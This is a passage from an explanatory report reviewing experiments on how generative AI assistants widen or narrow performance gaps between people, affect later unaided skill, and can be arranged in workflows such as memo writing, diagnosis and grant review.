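*Verified, not generated* (2026) finds roughly this division in earlier research. AI narrowed gaps between users where its output was reliably good or where it passed on expertise that weaker users lacked. For example, an assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer-support agents helped novices most. AI widened gaps or did harm where users had to decide what to accept. Because the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and outcomes, the comparison suggests an explanation but does not prove it.

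### An email from the boss

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* describes a test of the first pattern in Argentina between September and November 2025. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults an email from an imaginary boss about trouble at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance store. Participants had to read a short report with a chart and a table, then reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

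The researchers compared 520 people who had finished less than half of a degree after high school, or had never started one, with 654 who had finished more than half. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without AI. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, where zero is the average for less educated people who never had AI.

| | Less education | More education | Gap |
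|---|---|---|---|
| Task without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Later questions, never had AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, had AI for the task | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI closed about three quarters of the gap between less and more educated people on the task, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Once the assistant was gone, less educated people who had used it still trailed more educated people by a statistically significant 0.20 standard deviations. The assistant had therefore made their replies nearly as good as those of more educated people, but their understanding of the problem was still weaker.

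Earlier access to AI significantly raised the later scores of less educated people. More educated people gained less, and their gain was not significant. The difference between the two gains could easily be chance (p = 0.40), so these results don't show that only less educated people learned something. The improvement came entirely from an open question about the root cause of the problem, which participants had just explained in their replies. Two multiple-choice questions showed no effect.

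Differences between users probably shrank in large part because people handed in similar text. Among those who used the assistant, 64 percent copied its full text into their replies, and less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. More educated people gave the assistant more detailed instructions and more often mixed its text with their own.

The replies were graded by a language model, GPT-5-mini, which may have favoured AI-written text. Two students graded a tenth of the replies by hand without knowing who had used AI, and their scores correlated with the model's at above 0.9. Despite this high correlation, the model could still have overrated assisted replies by a constant amount. That would exaggerate the levelling only if the model overrated the less educated group's replies more, which is possible because that group copied more.

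### When weaker people only seem to gain more

A maximum score can produce the same pattern. Suppose the assistant improves every memo by three points on a scale that stops at 10. An analyst who would have scored 5 alone gets 8, but one who would have scored 9 alone gets only 10. The panel records gains of three points and one point, though the assistant helped both equally.

Among people with AI in Argentina, 13 percent of the less educated and 21 percent of the more educated scored at least 9.75 out of 10. The 10-point maximum may have slightly limited the more educated group's scores, but most people in both groups had room to improve.

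The concern is greater for a yes-or-no measure that Cruces and colleagues also report. With AI, the share of less educated people who found the root cause rose from 49.5 to 84.1 percent, and the share of more educated people rose from 64.7 to 88.1 percent. The gap fell from 15.2 to 4.0 percentage points, a reduction of about three quarters. But moving from 84 to 88 percent is harder than moving from 50 to 54, so it makes sense to compare odds as well. The more educated group's odds of finding the cause were 1.87 times as high without AI and 1.40 times as high with it. On a log-odds scale, the gap shrank by slightly less than half. AI narrowed the gap on both scales, but the size of the reduction depends on which scale is used.

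Regression to the mean is harder to spot. People who score far from average on one test tend to score closer to it on the next, which probably inflated the weaker BCG consultants' gains. Suppose the company sorts its analysts by one unassisted memo, and those scores have a reliability of 0.6. If the assistant then adds exactly one point to everyone's work, analysts who scored two points below average will seem to gain 1.8 points on average, and those who scored two points above will seem to gain 0.2.

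A control group solves this problem. If similar low scorers write their second memo without the assistant, they improve by 0.8 points, and subtracting that from 1.8 leaves the true gain of one point. Sorting people by something other than a test score, such as education, also avoids the problem, so regression to the mean can't explain the Argentinian result.

Researchers without a control group for each skill level can measure skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, did this with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. For each patient, Martin measured a radiologist's skill using only the other patients. Otherwise, one unusually bad reading could both lower the radiologist's measured skill and raise their apparent gain.

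Even a sound comparison of subgroups needs many people. With 25 analysts in each group, the standard error of the average gain was 0.57 points. If the company splits each group into a weaker and a stronger half, the standard error of the difference between the two halves' gains is twice as large, about 1.13 points. The weaker analysts would have to gain over two points more than the stronger ones before the company could rule out chance.

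### Business advice in Kenya

The clearest example of the opposite pattern is a 2023 field experiment, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). It included 640 Kenyan owners of businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. A random half got free access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the other half got standard business guides, which owners rarely use. Over the next two months, the researchers asked both groups four times about their revenue and profit.

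The researchers found no average effect, but businesses that had performed below the median beforehand did about 8 percent worse with the adviser than without it, while those above the median did about 15 percent better. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent for the weaker businesses and says the stronger ones "may have" gained over 15 percent.

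The harm is better established than the benefit. After a correction for testing several effects, the p-value is 0.02 for the loss among weaker businesses, 0.09 for the gain among stronger ones and 0.02 for the difference between them. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because each half had its own control group, and neither can a ceiling effect, because revenue has no upper limit. The researchers planned this comparison in advance.

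Otis and colleagues then looked for the reason in the messages. Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar numbers of questions about similar subjects, and a computer model could not tell the two groups apart from their questions or from the answers they received. But the two groups did different things next. Owners of stronger businesses described specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, while owners of weaker ones more often mentioned discounts and advertising. The researchers conclude that owners of stronger businesses were better at picking out the good advice from the mix of good and bad they received.

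The adviser was instructed to offer three to five strategies in answer to each question, and the average owner received about two dozen suggestions, so it mattered which ones the owner chose. An assistant that asked more about the business and then recommended one step would have left less to the owner's judgment.

But the online appendix by Otis and colleagues complicates the explanation. In the control group, which had no adviser, 41 percent of weaker businesses and 55 percent of stronger ones mentioned discounts or advertising. The adviser raised the figure for weaker businesses to 53 percent, close to that of stronger businesses without it. Discounts and advertising are therefore not obviously bad advice. They may have suited businesses with more cash or higher margins, or counting words may be too crude a method to tell a good discount from a bad one.

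Low revenue is also not the same as poor judgment, because an owner might recognize the best suggestion but be unable to afford it. The experiment randomized access to the AI adviser, not which suggestions people followed, and the researchers explored the messages only after seeing the unexpected result. A direct test would give some owners of weaker businesses the full list of suggestions and others a list that an experienced adviser had screened. If screening removed the harm, poor selection would be the likely cause.

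The appliance company's analysts could run into the same problem if they ask the assistant for "risks to consider" in Brazil. They will probably get a long and reasonable list, and an inexperienced analyst may spend her two pages on risks that apply to every country.

### Is working with an AI a separate skill?

If people differ in how well they select and question advice, the best analyst working alone may not be the best with an assistant. Riedl and Weidmann test this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* with multiple-choice answers from 667 people in the ChatBench data set. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B.

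They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. The chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Riedl and Weidmann model each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and let each question's difficulty change when AI is available. A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and a person whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. The model predicted answers that were held out from fitting clearly better than a model with one ability per person.

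People's ability alone and their ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34, which would mean that the first is a poor predictor of the second. Among people who had answered six questions alone, which gave a more precise measure of their unaided ability, the correlation was 0.64. That still allows for a separate skill in working with AI, but a much smaller one. Three to six questions are too few to rank individuals, so the company could not use this method to decide which analysts should get the assistant.

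AI also narrowed the differences between people. The standard deviation of ability fell from 1.18 to 0.76, or about 35 percent. Riedl and Weidmann report a reduction of 59 percent, which is the fall in variance, the square of the standard deviation. They acknowledge that the differences narrowed partly because abler people had limited room to improve.

Solo ability still helped people working with AI, but less than it helped them alone. In a further analysis, an advantage in solo ability that raises someone's chance of answering correctly from 50 to 73 percent alone would raise it only from 50 to about 61 percent with AI. The separate skill of working with AI helped slightly more on questions the AI tended to get right. If that skill consisted mainly of catching the AI's mistakes, one would expect it to help more on questions the AI tended to get wrong.

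Riedl and Weidmann suggest that the skill of working with AI consists of perspective-taking, which means considering what the AI knows and can do and writing to it accordingly. They had language models score people's messages for signs of it. People with higher scores did better with AI, while the link between the scores and how well people did alone was weaker and could have been due to chance. People also got better replies on questions where their messages showed more perspective-taking than was usual for them, which a fixed trait such as general intelligence can't explain.

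The scores are hard to interpret because they come from the same messages that produced the replies. Someone who tells the AI which step confused her has considered what information it lacks, but she has also written a clearer question. The researchers controlled for message length and readability but accept that they can't show perspective-taking caused the better results. Human raters also found perspective-taking hard to recognize, and the reliability of a single person's rating was only 0.13.

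Knowing when one is likely to be right may be another part of the skill. Martin found that radiologists who were less accurate without AI gained more from it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy also gained more. This makes sense, because someone who knows which of her answers are doubtful knows when to take advice. But the AI was an image-analysis system rather than a language model, and it raised average accuracy only from 90.1 to 90.6 percent, so there was little benefit to divide among the radiologists.

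*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that, among students, AI narrowed gaps associated with grades and prior knowledge but opened one between those more and less skilled at interacting with it. Novices who lacked that skill gained less, although they had the most room to improve.

### After the assistant is taken away

People may also change as they use an assistant. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, published in April 2026. Some of their 1,222 participants had help from GPT-5 on the first problems. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

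| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large difference in the first trial is partly an artefact of how Liu and colleagues excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, a test that people with AI could pass without knowing any arithmetic. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second trial, they used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. The difference in problems solved shrank to six points, which is still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping could be chance (p = 0.24).

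These results don't show that AI damaged an ability people already had. The control group had just solved eleven or more fraction problems by themselves, while many people in the AI group had copied answers, so lack of practice could explain the difference. Participants could also skip problems without losing money, since pay didn't depend on right answers.

Within the AI group of the second trial, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. This difference doesn't establish that asking for hints leaves later performance unharmed, because the people who chose each approach evidently differed from the start, even though their pretest scores were similar. People who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89 percent, well above the control group's 77 percent, although they and the control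 group had worked in much the same way.

Using an assistant can affect performance beyond a single session. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a 2025 paper by Bastani and colleagues on a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better on practice mathematics problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it.

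All these trials tested mathematics or reading comprehension, where questions have right answers. There is less evidence about judgment, and it does not show the same harm. The Argentinian participants understood their business problem at least as well after using AI, and the law students in the 2026 trial did no worse on a closed-book quiz. But both experiments tested people on material they had just worked through with AI, so neither shows whether an analyst who has used an assistant for a year would still notice what is missing from a folder on a new country.

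People's decisions about when to use an assistant may also get worse with experience. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks such as editing a sentence, but it saved 7.5 seconds. Those who had just used it overestimated the savings even more and chose it more often afterwards. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that higher-skilled people improved more each time they got feedback from an AI, which tended to widen the gap between them and less skilled people. People in that study chose when to seek feedback, so the higher-skilled may have improved more because they were more motivated.

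An assistant could improve judgment by showing people how sure to be. But *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) points out that an AI that is nearly always right, and appropriately confident, gives probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. A learner then gets little more than the right answers, which earlier research found ineffective for teaching people how confident to be. This is less of a problem for a question such as whether Brazil will be profitable, where even an excellent forecaster might say 40 percent.

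## Arranging the work between person and assistant

The appliance company can't quickly make its analysts more skilled, but it can decide how they use the assistant. The analyst writing the Brazil memo must choose whether to form her own view before consulting it, whether to have it draft or criticise, which parts to hand over, what reasons to ask for, and who decides what to recommend.

### Who answers first

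*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested the order of working alone and working with an assistant, on a task much like the memo. The 393 participants imagined being on a city council and decided whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused if lawsuits against it were dropped. They read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision. Whichever side they took, they earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging how far to trust them. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

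| Average essay score | AI for first third | AI throughout | AI for last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes allowed | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes allowed | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who began with the chatbot scored about twice as high as those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored higher, but no two of the four groups differed significantly. There is much stronger evidence that the best order depends on the time available (p < 0.001).

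The 30-minute results give little reason to use an assistant at all, since people who got it late scored the same as people who never had it. Late access did make essays less one-sided. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer averaged 3.4 with late access and 4.4 without AI, while the total number of arguments was about the same. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments for it after consulting the chatbot.

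The order made less difference in a trial with doctors, run between December 2024 and January 2025. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors the same written cases that Goh and colleagues had used to test GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid. This time they instructed GPT-4 to compare its opinion with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Doctors averaged 85 percent when they saw GPT-4's opinion first and 82 percent when they answered first and then revised. The difference could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more.

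Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). They spent ten to twelve minutes on each case, so this fits the result for short tasks in the essay experiment. Doctors did no better than the AI alone in either order.

Both groups did better than doctors using ordinary reference sources, but those doctors' score comes from first answers that they later revised with AI. As in the kidney trial, they may have put less effort into answers they knew they could change.

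When doctors answered first, they also gave the AI their answers, which made its "second opinion" less independent. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, even though it had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. The figure was 3 percent in 29 cases where the AI went first. If the analyst wants an independent opinion on Brazil, she should give the assistant the folder in a new conversation, without her draft.

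Starting alone takes time, so it works better when the analyst has a day to write a memo than when the memo is urgent. Starting with the assistant may limit what she thinks of later. Zhi and colleagues found that people who began with the chatbot made hardly any more arguments of their own when they had 30 minutes instead of 10, while those who began alone made about two more. If every argument in the analyst's finished memo was already in the assistant's first reply, she probably consulted the assistant too early.

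### Making people think before they accept

Asking for a person's own answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which put a small obstacle between people and the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), which predates today's chatbots, tested three of them. In the study, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A mock AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

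When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those who faced an obstacle, such as having to answer first or wait. People who saw the advice immediately found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those who faced an obstacle and 49 percent for those without AI. The obstacles therefore undid a little under half of the harm from bad advice. They did not improve results across all the meals, and answering first worked no better than waiting.

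Requiring people to write a reason for each decision has had clearer results with a language model. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), 129 students each wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately flawed, such as one that cited an invented theory. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 percent of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a reason accepted 41 percent, and they accepted sound suggestions at least as often as the other students did.

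The students who wrote reasons took much longer. Among those who did not accept every suggestion, the median time was about five minutes with reasons and two without. Half the suggestions were flawed, probably a far higher share than in ordinary use. If only 10 of every 100 were flawed, a person with the same acceptance rates would write 100 reasons to avoid two or three bad changes. That might be worthwhile for changes to the memo's recommendation, but probably not for changes to its punctuation.

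Other forcing methods have done less well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered none. The assumptions group accepted fewer faulty drafts than the "what if" group, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers found lower accuracy in the assumptions group than in the group without questions. Participants rated answering both kinds as the most helpful, although it did not clearly reduce their mistakes.

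Repetition is the obvious sign that a forcing method has become a formality. Some students in the writing experiment rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary", and many accepted a flawed suggestion with a remark as vague as "it's reasonable." A manager who finds such phrases throughout an analyst's notes can see what the analyst decided but has little evidence that the analyst thought it through.

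### Drafting or criticising

Chen and Chan's *Large Language Model in Creative Work* compared two roles for a language model in an experiment from the early days of ChatGPT. Experts and non-experts wrote advertisements without the model, with it as a "ghostwriter" that did most of the writing, or with it as a "sounding board" that commented on their drafts. Chen and Chan then ran the advertisements on social media and counted clicks.

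The sounding board improved the non-experts' advertisements and brought them closer in content to the experts'. The ghostwriter gave no significant benefit overall and made the experts' advertisements worse. Chen and Chan attribute the harm to anchoring, meaning that writers stayed too close to the model's draft. Anchoring can harm experts more because their own first drafts would probably have been better than the model's.

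The result was different for advertising images. A research summary from NYU Stern reports that images made entirely by AI drew up to 19 percent more clicks than those made by human experts, while using AI to modify the experts' images brought no significant improvement. The researchers suggest that working within an existing design limited the AI. This is compatible with the benefit of using AI as a sounding board, where the AI only comments and the person decides what to change. *How Do People Regard AI-Created Content?* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) likewise treats a person editing ChatGPT's draft and ChatGPT editing a person's draft as separate arrangements.

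Experienced analysts have some reason to write their own first draft and ask the assistant to criticize it. But the evidence for this is old, and a current model's draft may be better than the expert's. Criticism also saves less time, since the analyst still has to write the memo. The company can compare the two methods by having a few experienced analysts write some memos each way and having the panel score them all blind. If the experts' memos start to read like the novices' and score no higher, the assistant's drafts are probably making them worse.

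### Which parts each takes

In the pooled experiments, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but few researchers have assigned the parts at random. A word-guessing experiment comes close. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had groups search for a hidden word such as "compass". Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. After every guess, the player saw a score for how close the guess was in meaning to the hidden word. After each round, the best guess was passed to the next player. In mixed groups, each round was randomly assigned to a person or to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model.

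| Players | Average of each round's best score |
|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 87.8 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini only | 65.3 |

The mixed groups also beat human-only groups, although the human-only groups had caught up by the last two rounds. Mixing the groups therefore seems to have sped up the search without improving the final result.

Gemini tended to keep searching near the best guess so far, even when that guess was poor. In games among copies of Gemini, 37 percent of the words were different, compared with 58 percent in games that mixed Gemini with people. People tried more distant words, which gave Gemini better places to search. Gemini scored higher in mixed games than among copies of itself, but people scored no better in mixed games than with other people.

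This suggests having people propose varied directions and AI develop the promising ones. But the word game had an objective score that immediately showed which guess was best. Nobody can score a proposed market that way, so a team of analysts could spend its time developing the wrong idea. The company would need someone to judge the ideas at each stage, which takes time the game did not require.

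Another option is to divide the work among several assistants. In a 2026 experiment, *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* compared writers who had one assistant, either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, with writers who had both. The two assistants had separate roles; on argumentative essays, for example, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The 247 people in the analysis each wrote two short essays, with about five minutes for each.

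| | No AI | One assistant | Two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality (1–5 scale) | – | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| Similarity of ideas between writers | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |

Both arrangements improved the essays, and the difference in improvement between them could easily be due to chance. Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none, while the pair barely changed their variety. The paper concludes that the pair preserved more variety than the single assistant, but the direct comparison between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), and all the differences in similarity were small.

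The two assistants differed in both role and model, so the experiment also can't show which difference preserved the variety. GPT-5.2 scored the essays, including those it had helped with, though its rankings agreed fairly well with those of human raters on a sample. Writers with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, and one writer found it distracting to have suggestions popping up from both.

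This evidence gives little reason to use a second assistant for a single memo. A second assistant might be worth trying when ten analysts are each proposing a new market and the company wants ten different answers. If the analysts spend their time reconciling the assistants' comments and still propose the same three countries, the second assistant isn't helping.

### What reasons to ask for

The analyst also has to decide how much of the assistant's reasoning to read. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent on average, but every model except one also misled a noticeable number of people. Some people changed their answers because the analysis drew their attention to one striking detail or made one bad outcome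 especially vivid. An assistant's analysis of Brazil could sway her in the same way by opening with a dramatic currency crisis, even if every fact in it were true.

An assistant's reasons help most when the reader can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of earlier research, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The analyst could therefore ask the assistant for the folder page that supports each claim, which she can look up in a minute, rather than for a longer argument. *AI Watchdog* also cites evidence that people judged information better when an AI framed its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation.

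When a choice has no right answer, such as how to define success in Brazil, the analyst should ask for the best case for each option as well as a page reference, because the agent in Anthropic's trial seldom explained why an expert might prefer the other option. No experiment described here tests whether this reduces deference, and it gives her more to read. A manager can check whether it is working by asking her to argue for the option she rejected. If she can only repeat the assistant's case for the one she chose, she has probably accepted the assistant's choice without weighing the alternative.

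### Who makes the final choice

In most of these arrangements, the person sees the AI's advice and decides how to use it. The alternative is to have the person and the AI judge separately, then combine their judgments by a fixed rule.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a rule that uses the majority vote of several people on the items where the AI is least confident and the AI's answer on the rest. On rating tasks with known answers, the AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time and the people's vote was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the items where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI only 60.5 percent, and the rule gave significantly better results than the AI alone. The gain is limited by the number of these items. If they make up a tenth of the total, the rule adds about 1.1 percentage points (0.1 × 10.8).

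This rule won't work everywhere, since similar rules in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources. It works only if the AI is less confident on the cases where people are stronger, and the user has to establish that on earlier cases.

When the judgments are scores, a formula can average them. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) explains that some testing programmes do this with human and machine scores for written answers, because part of the random error in each cancels out. Suppose a panel's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the true quality of the work and an AI's scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.35 with each other, as they would if their errors were unrelated, their equally weighted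 average has a correlation with true quality of

(0.7 + 0.5) / √(2 + 2 × 0.35) = 0.73,

which is slightly better than the panel alone. If they share many errors and have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the average falls to 0.67, and the company would do better to ignore the AI or give it much less weight.

The scores also need a common scale. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' scores for applications to two British research councils differed from experts' scores in average and spread, so only the rankings could be compared. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models rated accepted conference papers higher than rejected ones, but used a narrower part of the scale than human reviewers.

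The usual remedy is to subtract each source's average from its scores and divide the results by its standard deviation. Suppose the panel's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the AI's average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Proposal A gets 7 from the panel and 7.5 from the AI, while proposal B gets 5 and 8.5. A has the higher raw average, 7.25 to 6.75. After rescaling, A gets 1 from the panel and 0 from the AI, while B gets 0 and 2, so B has the higher average, 1.0 to 0.5. The raw average gave the AI's opinion only a quarter of the influence of the panel's because the AI's scores varied a quarter as much.

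Rescaling can also give an uninformative AI too much influence. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that when language models wrote entire reviews, they gave high scores to papers of every quality and scored strong papers barely higher than weak ones. Stretching such scores would mostly magnify noise. The weight given to the AI's scores should therefore be based on past cases, or be small until there are some.

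Formulas are much better suited to combining scores than essays. The average of a 6 and an 8 is a usable score, but combining a memo that recommends entering Brazil with one that recommends staying out would produce a memo that contradicts itself. The company can still average the memos' numerical estimates, such as market size, and leave the argument to one writer.

A formula for combining a panel's scores with an AI's is easy to apply, but the panel members must give their scores before they see the AI's. The formula also leaves out anything they know that their scores don't reflect. If the panel keeps overriding the result for the same reason, the formula or the scoring criteria are missing something.

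### Ranking twenty grant proposals

Suppose a foundation has three reviewers and can fund five of twenty proposals. Nobody has tested the plan below as a whole, and most of the evidence for its parts comes from other kinds of work.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each reviewer scores all twenty alone and writes a short reason | Partly tested | Starting alone reduced one-sidedness in essays when AI came later, but the effect on grant scores is unknown |
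| 2. The assistant scores each proposal without seeing the reviewers' scores | Inferred | GPT-4's opinions overlapped more with doctors' answers when it had seen them |
| 3. Reviewers read the assistant's critique, with page references but no score | Partly tested | AI comments led conference reviewers to revise their reviews, but nobody has shown that decisions improved |
| 4. Reviewers record every changed score and the reason for it | Partly tested | Written reasons helped students reject flawed suggestions |
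| 5. A formula combines the assistant's scores with the reviewers' original scores | Partly tested | Combination has worked on some rating tasks with known answers |
| 6. The reviewers settle the close cases and sign the decision | Inferred | The foundation needs someone accountable for its choices |
| 7. Some second looks take place without AI | Inferred | Random assignment can isolate the critique's effect |

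The formula in step 5 uses the reviewers' original scores because their revised scores already reflect the assistant's critique. Adding the assistant's scores to the revised ones would count its opinion twice. The foundation then has two rankings, one from the formula and one from the revised scores. It can fund the proposals that are in the top five of both and use the meeting to discuss those that are in the top five of only one.

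For step 7, the foundation randomly chooses five proposals for each reviewer to reconsider without the critique, and never chooses the same proposal for two reviewers. Fifteen of the sixty second looks are then done without AI, and at least two reviewers still reconsider each proposal with the critique. The reviewers should not discuss the proposals until they have finished.

If reviewers raise their scores by an average of 0.8 points after reading the critique and 0.1 points after looking again without it, the critique's estimated effect is 0.7 points. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error is about 0.3, so one round can detect only a large effect. Pooling four similar rounds would halve the standard error.

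This comparison shows how far the assistant moves the reviewers, but not whether it moves them in the right direction. To check that, the foundation can have outside experts compare the proposals that entered the top five after the critique with those that dropped out, without using AI or knowing which are which. If the experts usually prefer the proposals that dropped out, the foundation should stop showing reviewers the critique, even if the reviewers say it helps.
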